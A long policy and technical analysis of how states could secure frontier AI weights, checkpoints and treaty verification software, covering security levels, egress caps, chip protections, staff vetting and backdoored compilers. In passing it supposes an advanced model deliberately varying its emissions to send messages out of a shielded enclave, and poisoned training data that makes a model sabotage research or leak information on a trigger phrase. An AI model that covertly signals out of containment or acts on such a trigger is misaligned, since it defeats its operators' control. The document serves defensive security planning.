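NIST is the US government's standards agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and helps develop standards for them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a joint draft by CAISI and NIST's computer security staff, divides a data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and analyzes the threats to each. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff, all of which a related initiative will cover. Most of the attacks that distinguish a state from a criminal gang fall into those omitted areas. The draft was open for public comment until September 25, and the framework for the whole data center is still in progress.

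NIST's guidelines do not apply to US national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. An agreement covering military AI therefore could not just cite the guidelines and assume that every relevant cluster followed them.

Older security standards leave gaps in AI data centers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, examined how widely used standards apply to a single-owner data center that trains leading models. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips inside it, at speeds those tools may not be able to handle. Administrators control the servers through small built-in management computers, and an intruder who takes over that system can spread through the cluster. Developers also save checkpoints,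 or copies of a partly trained model, so that they can resume training after a fault. A checkpoint is as portable as the finished weights, but FAI found that existing standards do not protect checkpoint systems well enough. Outside classified facilities, the standards also rarely call for enough protection against radio emissions and similar leaks.

FAI recommends an overlay, which adds AI-specific requirements to NIST's general catalog of security controls. This is quicker than starting from scratch, and many of the existing controls still apply. The drawback for A and B is that one government's agency would maintain the catalog and could change it at any time. A and B could instead copy a fixed edition into an annex and amend it only by mutual agreement.

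Anthropic notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading AI companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A rival can learn from a published framework what a company intends to do, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) argues that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to check whether the company has done it.

### Matching a level to each asset

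Requiring SL5 for everything would waste money and slow work that doesn't need that much protection. Negotiators could instead choose a level for each asset.

1. Describe the worst result if an attacker copies the asset, and the worst result if an attacker alters it.
2. Name the most capable attacker who would consider that result worth the effort, including the state that hosts the asset.
3. Estimate how long the asset will stay valuable and whether the owner could replace it after a loss.
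4. Set the level that stops this attacker, and apply it to every system that can reach the asset. A password server that can open an SL5 vault needs SL5 too.
5. If nobody can reach that level yet, reduce the exposure by keeping fewer copies, storing them offline or delaying their use.

For A and B, these steps lead to roughly the following levels.

| Asset | Main need | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
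| Leading models' weights | Confidentiality | SL5, with SL4 as a stopgap | A theft is permanent and worth a state's best effort |
| Older weights | Confidentiality | SL3 or SL4 | Criminals could still misuse or publish them |
| Verification software | Integrity | SL5, with the host as an attacker | One hidden change can falsify every later report |
| Signing keys | Confidentiality | SL5, with the host as an attacker | A thief can forge reports, though the parties can replace a key |
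| Audit records | Both | SL4 while they remain sensitive | Logs can reveal research, though commitments expose changes |

Models that failed the joint safety test need the same security level as the leading models, but they are easier to protect because B can keep them on disconnected drives. This avoids the hardest part of SL5, which is isolating a model that has to serve users. B could also delete them, although A would have trouble confirming that no copy was left.

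Signing keys need different measures from weights even at the same security level, because they are so small. If a zone's only outbound connection is limited to one megabit per second, copying out a terabyte of weights takes about three months, but copying out a 32-byte key takes less than a millisecond. The parties therefore have to keep keys inside hardware that never releases them, and replace them on a schedule so that a stolen key eventually stops being useful even if nobody notices the theft.

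The right security level for older weights depends on which models others already have. RAND points out that protecting a particular copy serves no purpose once the model is public. Until then, SL3 may be enough if rival states have better models of their own and the remaining danger is a criminal who would publish the weights. If the agreement slows development and old models keep their value, automatically lowering their protection after two years would be a mistake.

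The strongest case for SL3 on current models treats it as a temporary compromise. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts SL3 for the models of its time because it would keep criminals from stealing the weights and spreading them. It says that assurance of safety would require SL5, but that even a careful company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would then rush ahead. That argument is much weaker under an agreement that also binds the competitors.

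A few of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures could stop any attacker. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, calls SL3 "well below" what a company needs against China. An agreement that relied on SL3 to protect its most valuable weights would therefore be taking a large risk on a minority view.

SL4 is easier to defend as a permanent choice for files that a state would steal if a routine operation were enough, but would not target with one of its few top-priority operations. Audit records that lose their value after a few months are an example. SL4 is also the most that A and B could reasonably demand for leading models until the equipment for SL5 exists. Meanwhile, they could limit what those models do and where they run.

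### Who could certify a rival's security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, studies seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that these systems work less well when any of four elements is weak: a capable lead institution, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. It then outlines four governance approaches for American AI developers.

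| Approach | Why companies would comply | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Law, inspections and possible suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Access to government contracts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Reputation | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
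| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

All four are domestic. Mitch and colleagues think government enforcement has the best chance of stopping states, and A and B would each need something like it at home because private companies own most of the clusters. It would fit the view in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) that Washington should treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. But no regulator has authority over both states, and A has no more reason to trust a certificate from B's regulator than a statement from one of B's companies.

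The approach based on federal contracts transfers better because it works by withholding a benefit and needs no power to punish. A and B could keep a joint list of clusters that may run leading models, and add a cluster only when inspectors acceptable to both have approved it. A cluster that later failed a check would be removed from the list. The weakness of this approach is that A could reject B's clusters over trivial faults to slow its rival, and B would do the same in return, so the states would need a quick way to settle disputes.

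An industry consortium could help write the technical requirements, since its engineers know which measures are practical on a working cluster. As a certifier, though, it would have the same problem as a national regulator, because its members answer to their governments. Self-regulation would give A almost nothing to examine.

The best choice of inspector is different for model weights and verification software. B wants to protect its own weights from theft, and A partly shares that interest because a third party could use a stolen model against both of them. A worries that B will spend too little on security, so A can accept fairly general evidence. Giving A detailed evidence would be dangerous for B, because A is also the most likely thief. Their interests conflict over verification software, and A will want its own engineers to examine the devices.

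Joint inspection therefore suits verification software best. Engineers from A and B could check the equipment together, seal it and compare the code with the agreed version, and each side would see everything the other saw. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, recommends placing independent examiners inside AI companies and compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee work in defense contractors' factories. Resident inspectors from A would notice changes made between formal visits, but they would also have far more time to spy or recruit B's employees, so B would probably confine them to the monitoring equipment.

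In shared red-teaming, skilled people from both states attack a system to find weaknesses that a checklist would miss. The SL4 benchmark already requires both automated and manual attempts to extract weights. B is unlikely to let A's hackers try this on its real models, but a mixed team could attack a replica cluster filled with meaningless data of the same size as the weights, while inspectors confirmed that the replica matched the real facility. If the two states used a common design, a flaw that A found in the replica would also exist in A's own clusters, which gives A a reason to report it. A might still keep quiet, repair its own clusters under a pretext and use the flaw against B. Requiring the testers to work in mixed pairs would make this harder, though it would not prevent a spy agency from searching for flaws elsewhere.

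Inspectors from third countries suit weight security better, because B needs to keep details from A. They could examine B's vaults and tell A only whether B meets each requirement. Both states would have to find a country that neither controls and that has enough people who understand AI hardware, and few countries may qualify. Either state could also bribe or hack the inspectors. Because the inspectors would hold information about both sides' weaknesses, their office would need its own security level.

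The agreement would also need to state how thorough a check has to be. Brundage proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of AI companies. Used alongside the security levels, such a scale would show how much reason A has to believe B's claim to meet SL4.

### What a security clause would have to specify

A clause for A and B could read roughly like this in plain words, with the numbers as placeholders for negotiation.

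1. The rules cover the weights of every model above an agreed size, with all checkpoints and backups, as well as the verification software, its signing keys and the audit records.
2. Each state protects these assets at the levels in the annex. For verification software and signing keys, the state that owns the building counts as an attacker.
3. The annex lists the minimum measures. A facility that has all of them still fails if testers can extract the dummy weights or alter the software unnoticed.
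4. Each state meets SL3 on the day the agreement takes effect and SL4 within 18 months. A joint committee decides when SL5 is achievable, and every facility must meet it within six months of that decision.
5. Until a facility reaches the level its models need, the state limits the number of copies and runs no model that the committee has marked as too valuable for that facility.
6. Joint teams inspect the verification equipment. Third-country inspectors examine the protection of weights and report only whether the facility meets each requirement.
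7. A mixed team attacks a replica of each common design every year. It reports every flaw to both states at once, and they repair it within 30 days.
8. A state that suspects a theft or an alteration informs the other within 72 hours, even if it is not yet sure.
9. A facility that fails leaves the joint list until it passes a new inspection. An independent panel settles disputes within 60 days.
10. A state that withdraws gives 12 months' notice and keeps all protection and monitoring in place during that time.

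The eighth provision would be hard to enforce. A state that reports a theft admits a weakness, tells its rival that someone has stolen a powerful model, and may reveal how it discovered the loss. Governments that learn of a theft through espionage would be especially reluctant to report it. A and B could encourage reporting by waiving penalties for a facility whose owner reports a theft promptly, and by reserving the heaviest penalties for thefts that owners hide.

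The fourth and fifth provisions would probably cause more argument before signature. If leading companies are at or just below SL3, some of their facilities might fail to meet the standard on the first day, and a strict reading of the fifth provision would then keep their best models switched off until those facilities met it. A state that was ahead in AI would lose more from such a pause than one that was behind, so it would press for a longer transition. Its rival would then have reason to suspect that it wanted the extra time for something other than security.

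## Securing model weights against a state

To move a cluster from SL3 to SL5, its owner must isolate the network, harden the building, secure the chips, vet the staff and check the suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues set requirements for each in version 0.1 of their draft standard, dated March 2026. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design, because the team wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Owners would add these measures to the controls the US government already requires for secret computer systems.

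Government agencies have long used some of the measures, such as shielded rooms, double-door entrances and pairs of encryption devices. Other measures depend on features that current AI chips lack. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or near SL3, and no leading developer is known to have worked under all of the measures.

### Isolating the network

The draft places one isolated zone inside another. Researchers write code and run experiments in the outer zone, which Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network. It has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which hold the systems that read protected weights directly. These systems are used for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and interpretability research, which studies how a model works by examining its internal numbers. A researcher outside the enclave can send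 the model a question and receive an answer while the weights stay inside.

The air gap removes the remote connections that most intruders use. It will not keep out a state by itself, since RAND's experts thought that an OC5 attacker could probably reach an average company's air-gapped network digitally. With the enclave in place, an attacker who takes over a researcher's computer can query the model but cannot open the weights file. The attacker also cannot simply install new tools in the enclave, because its machines run only programs that the owner has tested and signed. The attacker can still try to exploit the traffic that must cross the boundary: new software going in, answers coming out, and people carrying drives.

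The outer zone may span several sites, including offices far from the data center. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers. If one has a flaw or a hidden back door, the other still protects the data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) applies the same "Rule of Two" when agencies protect classified data with commercial products. The second device helps less if both manufacturers use the same chip or code library. It also makes the link less reliable, because a failure in either device cuts it. The draft leaves open how to provide spares.

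A state can also record encrypted traffic today and try to decrypt it years later. The draft doesn't address this directly, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend encryption designed to resist quantum computers for the second-highest level of their scale. The draft also requires devices validated under a US government standard and suggests NSA-certified ones if the government cooperates. State B would be very unlikely to send its secrets through equipment certified by A's intelligence agency, so countries would probably choose different devices.

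### What an egress cap can hold back

An egress cap limits how many bits can leave an enclave each second. The owner builds it into hardware, because an intruder who controlled the software could lift a software limit. The cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it. If S is the size of the weights in bits and R is the cap in bits per second, the time needed to copy them out is

T = S / R

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 250 years at 1 kilobit per second, but about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second.

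| Cap | Weights (1 terabyte) | Source code (10 megabytes) | One page of notes (3 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 22 hours | 24 seconds |
| 25 kilobits per second | 10 years | 53 minutes | 1 second |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 80 seconds | Under 0.1 second |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 1 second | Under 0.001 second |

Thiergart and colleagues leave owners to set the cap according to the size of the model and the threat. An agreement meant to last ten years would need a cap of about 25 kilobits per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 800 tokens of text per second, enough for about 16 AI agents that each produce 50 tokens per second, if all of their output left the enclave.

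Companies close to automating AI research may want to run thousands of agents. A thousand agents at the same speed would need to send out 200 kilobytes per second, and at that rate an attacker could extract the weights in 58 days. If nine-tenths of the tokens are intermediate reasoning that can stay inside the enclave, the owner can lower the cap to 20 kilobytes per second, extending the time to 19 months. The draft suggests removing that reasoning before an answer leaves, combining results, or sending out only high-level plans for experiments, for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

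The simple formula can overstate the protection. Many models still work reasonably well when each weight takes up half a byte, so a thief could compress the file and halve the time. If the owner keeps copies in four enclaves, the thief could also take a different quarter from each, so a cap has to limit the combined flow from every enclave that holds the same model. Together, compressing the file and splitting the theft would reduce ten years to 15 months. The method also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the owner needs. At 25 kilobits per second, a thief could copy a model with only a billion weights in under four days.

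The formula can also understate the protection, because a thief has to share the connection with legitimate work. If the owner records what each user sends, a thief who hides in 1 percent of the traffic needs a hundred times as long. The cap is only useful if guards and locked equipment stop people from carrying out copies, since a drive that fits in a pocket can hold the whole model.

A connection with capped bandwidth can still carry enough text to train an imitation of the model. At 25 kilobits per second, about 25 billion tokens leave the enclave in a year, and the distillation that American agencies have alleged also involved billions of tokens. A rival that read all the model's legitimate outputs might reproduce some of its abilities without touching the weights, so the outer zone has to protect the outputs as well. Under an international agreement, reports to the verifier also use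 part of the bandwidth cap, and auditing equipment could leak data.

### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave has to fit inside one facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the egress cap has to travel on encrypted drives. This would disrupt training across several data centers, because they have to exchange very large files frequently.

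In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different parts of a batch of data and then combine their proposed changes to the weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes per change, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. Sending it through a 25-kilobit-per-second connection would take about 20 years. A courier with a case of drives could deliver it in a day, an average of about 185 megabits per second. But the sites would then exchange changes only once a day, while a training run that exchanges them every ten seconds does so 8,640 times a day.

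Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the courier could support reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The model could practice at separate sites all day, and each night the sites could combine what it had learned. They call the idea speculative and ask for better ones.

The team also asks whether anyone can secure a long-distance network connection against a state, even by using several encryption devices in a row. If so, a later version of the standard could allow fast links between enclaves, so training across sites could continue. Otherwise, a developer that follows the standard may have to put all the chips for a leading model in one place.

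Requiring declared training to stay at single sites would have mixed results for states A and B. Training spread over many data centers is harder for a verifier to find, and the rule would give A fewer places in B to watch, although it would do nothing about a secret run that ignored it. But a single site is also easier to sabotage. If the two states fear an attack on their data centers more than a theft, they might prefer to accept some risk on the links between sites.

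### Hardening the building

For construction, the draft relies on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a complete, windowless enclosure, with soundproofing to keep people outside from overhearing conversations. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot be open at the same time, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it away.

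The building also has to block side channels. Working electronics give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, both of which can reveal what they are processing. The draft calls for radio shielding, power equipment that hides the variation, and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that process protected weights need a second layer of shielding that reduces signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across most radio frequencies. This is because Thiergart and colleagues are also concerned that an advanced model could deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send messages.

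These measures make it much harder to break in, plant a device or eavesdrop from nearby. Offices have used them for decades, but an AI cluster needs large power lines and heavy cooling, and every cable and pipe has to pass through the shielding without weakening it. The team expects that SL5 may require an updated directive. The team has not settled how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems that protected areas share, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

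Specialists also disagree about how much of this is worth paying for. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts on protecting research ideas, some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, while most of those who had worked in intelligence considered them essential against a state. The intelligence specialists have more experience with state attackers, but the information that might prove them right is probably classified.

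Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The team asks whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval. In an agreement, a certificate from B's own company would give A very little assurance.

### Keeping the weights unreadable on the chips

An ordinary computer, called the host, usually controls an AI chip and loads its programs and data. Whoever controls the host can normally read the chip's memory. The draft requires the chip to block that access itself, with settings that the host cannot change. The chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt them internally, and encrypt the results before the host could access them. Chips would also encrypt everything they sent one another, so a device on the cable between them would capture only encrypted data.

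Every program in an enclave needs a valid signature, including the small routines that carry out individual mathematical operations. But an intruder who controls the host may still be able to combine approved operations, each harmless by itself, in an order that sends weights out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current products lack a defense against it. One possible defense is for the chip's firmware to check that operations follow an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another, merging many operations into one larger program and checking it as a whole, would not require the chip maker's help but would make the software harder to write.

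Commercial confidential computing already provides part of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on recent Nvidia chips:

1. The host's processor creates a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the host's operating system cannot read.
2. The AI chip starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connections to the processor and to other AI chips.
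3. The processor and the AI chip each produce an attestation.
4. A remote user checks both attestations, and the AI chip releases the keys for the session only if they are valid.

Confidential computing protects weights against a dishonest cloud administrator or malicious software on the host. The protection depends on the processor working correctly, as well as the AI chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, concludes that an intruder who compromises the protected virtual machine effectively defeats the AI chip's protection too. The SL5 draft therefore calls for chips that protect their memory without relying on the processor.

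The larger gap is in physical security. Chip makers design confidential computing to protect against attackers who control the software, but not against those who can open the machine and attach equipment. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, describes a design that protects against the cloud company's software but relies on the company not to tamper with the hardware. This division is odd because the same company typically runs both the software and the building.

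Two attacks demonstrated in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that this exclusion matters in practice. Both used a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the processor encrypting identical data at the same memory address the same way each time, which gives an observer patterns to exploit. Fixing this requires changing the processor's hardware. TEE.fail puts the cost of its equipment below $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, although that attacker would still have to get into the building.

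TEE.fail worked against the latest protected virtual machines from Intel and AMD, and SecurityWeek reported that it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which depend on those virtual machines. Intel and AMD replied that attacks requiring physical access were outside their products' scope. The AMD primer takes the same view, arguing that the attacks confirm the limits of the design. It adds that AMD has begun to cover some physical attacks, but a design that still trusts the host not to tamper with the hardware cannot meet the SL5 requirement for tamper protection.

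How much the gap matters depends on who owns the building. *TEE Anchor* points out that these attacks are harder in closely guarded data centers because the attacker needs physical access to the hardware. If B keeps its weights in its own data center, B's guards can make up for some of the weakness, and the main danger is a technician whom A has recruited. If B rents chips in a third country, the building's owner can take as long as needed to attach a device, perhaps on the orders of that country's government. If A relies on attestation from chips in B's building, then B, the party under suspicion, controls both the hardware and the guards, a situation commercial confidential computing was never meant to handle.

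The SL5 draft calls for chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response, and for protection of every part that handles unencrypted data. It also requires chips to reject firmware that their manufacturer has not signed. This stops a thief from loading altered firmware, but if A's government forced a chip company to sign a malicious update, B's chips would accept it as genuine. B would need to examine every update before installing it, or buy chips from a company that A's government could not compel.

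Chip makers need years to add such features, so buyers have to ask for them before a design is final. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable chips as an open question. Until such chips are available, owners will have to depend more on guards, sealed equipment and the egress cap.

### Vetting the people with access

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. The lowest covers ordinary company access, and the highest covers custodians who work directly with the weights. Everyone completes a form modeled on the one for US government clearances. The company also interviews people in the top two levels and checks their answers against references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring and personal restrictions also increase with the level. People at the third level report foreign contacts and accept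 limits on second jobs, people at the fourth give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

Important operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian. Two authorized people must also be present whenever anyone is in a protected area. These rules stop a bribed or angry employee from stealing the weights alone, which is the most likely kind of insider theft. They are weaker against a state, which has the patience to place or recruit two insiders.

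Suppose a company has 50 custodians, two of whom secretly work for a rival, and it assigns a random pair to each of three daily shifts. The chance that the two spies share any given shift is 1 in 1,225, but the chance that they share at least one of the 1,095 shifts in a year is about 59 percent. If they can choose their own shifts, they can work together whenever they like. Random assignment therefore helps mainly by delaying their first shared shift, and the company still needs the egress cap and exit searches to limit what two people can take.

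Private companies also find it harder than governments to identify such people, because they can use only sources they can legally access, whereas a government can check its intelligence files. California and Illinois restrict some kinds of employee monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues have not worked out how to run equivalent checks on foreign staff, and they describe their system as the best that is feasible for private companies but ask whether it is enough. If it isn't, companies would need classified contracts, intelligence from the government or new laws.

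The evidence suggests private screening isn't enough for SL5. RAND's experts thought an OC5 attacker would very likely manage to place an agent at an average company. Better private screening would reduce that risk, but it can't reveal a false identity that a foreign intelligence service has spent years building if the only evidence is secret. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort that would cover staff as well as hardware, software and facilities. Under an agreement, governments would have a direct reason to help because they would be answerable for any theft. Government screening has limits too, since US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches.

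### Checking suppliers and incoming data

An attacker who alters a chip in the factory may be able to bypass every other protection. The draft requires companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously, and extend the same security requirements to the suppliers' own suppliers. Companies inspect important parts for signs of tampering, for example with X-rays or electrical tests. They also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

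These checks are good at finding counterfeits and careless tampering but weaker against a few altered parts in a large delivery. If a rival has altered 10 chips out of 10,000 and the owner tests 200 at random, the sample has only about an 18 percent chance of including an altered chip. Even if an altered chip is tested, it may pass, because a hidden back door can leave all the tested features working normally. The draft recommends using several suppliers where possible, but few companies make leading AI chips, and A and B may depend on the same ones.

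Data can also carry an attack into an isolated network. A rival could plant text on public websites, hoping a developer will train on it, and the trained model might then sabotage research or leak information when a certain phrase appears in its input. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to be held in a physically separate area until automated tools have screened it. Anything the tools flag stays in quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample.

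The amount of data makes human review difficult. Suppose a developer brings in 10 trillion tokens and the tools flag one in 10,000. Reviewers would have a billion tokens to read, or around 750 million words. At 250 words per minute, that would take 25 people a full working year. Reading a sample is practical, but a sample can easily miss a small amount of poisoned text. The team states that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that fully addressing the threat will take research breakthroughs. If the developer records which tools screened which data, it can at least recheck old data when the tools improve.

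### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A cap on outbound data that would make copying out the weights take centuries does almost nothing to protect the methods that produced them. Ten megabytes can hold a large amount of source code, and transferring that much takes less than a day even at 1 kilobit per second.

Theft of training methods matters most if an agreement limits computing power. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the same result would need an eighth of the computing power after two years, and a cheater with stolen methods could train a forbidden model on a much smaller hidden cluster.

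The RAND team identified 44 ways to steal ideas. It took 38 from the earlier list for weights and added six that matter more for ideas, including spying on screens, drawing information out of employees in conversation, and learning from people who have left the company. The team then defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) to match the five classes of attacker. A company applies these levels on top of suitable protection for its weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

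At ISL2 and above, the main defense is to divide ideas among compartments, so that a thief who gets into one learns little about the others. The RAND team illustrates this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe would perform with different data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets an answer | What an intruder in her team's systems could get |
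|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files | The whole recipe |
| ISL2 | The other team's leader sends a summary | The summary |
| ISL3 | A cleared researcher writes a summary without the secret details, and monitoring software logs the transfer | The summary, with a record of the transfer |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark | A summary that investigators can trace |
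| ISL5 | Two people carry it from a separate building on a drive, after a security officer reviews it | The summary, with no network path to the other team |

At ISL5, Dr. Chen would not even know who worked on the recipe. Staff could not work on protected ideas from home or belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. The company would restrict their travel and might require them to live on or near the site. Only people cleared by a single country would have access, which would exclude many researchers because the field is international.

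A and B could reasonably set a lower level for ideas than for weights. ISL3 requires roughly what defense contractors already do. It would stop most criminals and careless employees but not a determined state, so any limit on computing power would have to allow for the spread of better methods. The two states may also want some ideas to spread, and techniques that make models safer would be obvious candidates for publication. The RAND team takes no position on which ideas to protect.

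### What it costs researchers

Researchers who study the inside of a model often work interactively, running a few lines of code and looking at the result before deciding what to try next. The draft forbids this inside a weight enclave, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. If approval took two hours, someone who normally tried 40 variations a day would manage about four. Some of that work is safety research, so a strict enclave could slow efforts to understand a dangerous model as well as to improve it.

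The outer zone is more flexible. Researchers can test new code there without a full human review, and models can run their own experiments on confined machines with limited privileges. But every computer connected to the zone, including those in remote offices, must be in a protected room. Only custodians, who hold the highest level of clearance, may enter without an escort. A company with 300 researchers would have to clear nearly all of them to that level or provide many escorts. If one escort could watch five people, 240 researchers without that clearance would need 48 escorts on duty at a time. Clearing everyone would be easier to manage, but it would give a foreign intelligence service many more custodians to try to recruit.

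Isolation also has a commercial cost, because a model on an isolated network cannot answer customers over the internet. A company would have to sell access to less sensitive models instead. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less as more of leading models' value comes from research they do inside the company. RAND has separately designed a secure data center for inference, but the draft's air gap would still be very expensive for a company that depends on selling its best model.

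The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed mainly about whether the strictest security measures were worth the cost. Both sides generally accepted that these measures would be costly and that a state could get past anything weaker. For companies bound by the same agreement, the decision would depend more on how a theft would affect the agreement than on what they might lose to competitors.

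## Making verification software that both sides can trust

Unlike security measures for model weights, verification software has to work in a building whose owner may want it to fail. State A needs the software in state B's cluster to report every violation, but B needs it to report nothing else.

### Five jobs and how each can go wrong

In Cankaya's draft design, network taps on B's cluster compute fingerprints (hashes) of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. Both states store these fingerprints as commitments, and B keeps the underlying data. Later, A picks a random sample of the commitments, and B enters the matching data into an isolated auditing room in B's building. Computers there check whether the data match the commitments and whether the chips' work was allowed, then release a short report to both states. Either state could gain by tampering with any of these steps.

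| Job | If B, the prover, alters it | If A, the verifier, alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint traffic | Forbidden work leaves a false fingerprint or none | The tap sends out B's data disguised as fingerprints |
| Store commitments | B swaps an incriminating record for a harmless one | A claims that B's genuine records don't match |
| Choose samples | B knows in advance which records to keep clean | A aims every check at B's most valuable research |
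| Compare results | A mismatch counts as a match | False mismatches force B to disclose more |
| Release a report | A never receives the bad result | The wording or timing of the report carries secrets |

Simple procedures can protect two of the jobs. If both states store every commitment, neither can change one without contradicting the other's copy. To choose samples fairly, each state can commit to a secret random number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the software combines them. Neither state can steer the choice, as long as refusing to reveal a number counts as failing the check. Fingerprinting and comparison are harder to protect, because the device doing either job has to read B's secrets, and A has to rely on the result.

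### Why publishing the code is not enough

B fears that A's tap contains hidden code that steals B's data. The code could encrypt the data and send it in place of fingerprints, and B could not tell by looking, because both resemble random digits. Suppose the tap sends out 1,000 fingerprints a second, each 32 bytes long, and the hidden code replaces one in every 100 with a piece of B's data. The tap would leak 320 bytes a second. Copying a terabyte of weights at that rate would take about 99 years, but a signing key would fit in a single fingerprint.

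A fears hidden code that falsifies reports. A few extra lines of code in the tap might make it stop recording when a certain sequence of bytes passes through, and start again when another one does. Such code could go undetected through years of testing, because testers would almost never send the first sequence by chance.

The two states can tolerate different amounts of leakage. Cankaya argues that a small hidden flow of data to or from B's chips is acceptable, since useful AI work needs a much larger one. In the auditing room, devices that A controls handle weights, training data and customers' messages, so a leak of even a few bits to A could matter.

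Publishing the source code does not remove either fear, because chips don't run source code. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, firmware loads them, and a chip carries them out. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can insert a back door into a program whose source is clean, and can copy the same trick into later versions of itself. The chip can also contain a back door. Cankaya cites researchers who made one by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuitry, so an electron microscope would show almost no trace of it.

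Cankaya therefore suggests that, even after an inspection, a state should not trust a processor made outside its own country, or any software that its own people did not write and that nobody can formally verify.

### Less code to trust, and a way to match it

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a security claim to hold, so A and B should keep it small. If programmers left one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines, an operating system of 30 million lines would have 3,000 of them, while a device with 3,500 lines would probably have none. Devices that small can do useful work. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an academic design in which a small "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before releasing any output. Its prototype needed 3,543 lines of hardware description.

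Cankaya's network taps would be simpler than a general computer, with fixed circuits that read the addressing information on each data packet and never interpret its contents. They would run no software for an attacker to exploit. The complicated work moves to the auditing room, where each side pairs a small trusted device, the instructor, with ordinary AI chips, the executor. The instructor sends the executor the inputs of a computation but withholds the result B claimed, so an altered executor cannot fake a match. The executor can still cause false alarms by producing wrong answers, and it handles B's secrets, so it has to stay behind an air gap.

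Reproducible builds let both sides check that the program the devices load was compiled from the published source. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because the compiler adds details such as the date or a folder name. If engineers remove these differences, the same source and compiler always produce the same file. A and B can then each compile the program at home and compare hashes. A match shows that nobody inserted anything during compilation on only one side. Free software projects such as Debian have used this method for years.

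If both states use the same corrupted compiler, however, their hashes will match and both programs will contain the back door. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a check for this. Engineers take the suspect compiler's source, compile it with an unrelated compiler, and use the result to compile the source again. Unless the unrelated compiler contains the same trick, the final file will match the suspect compiler only if the suspect is clean. A and B could each supply one of the two compilers.

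### What formal proofs can cover

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. A routine that compares two 32-byte fingerprints has about 10<sup>154</sup> possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test them all. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the gold standard for high assurance.

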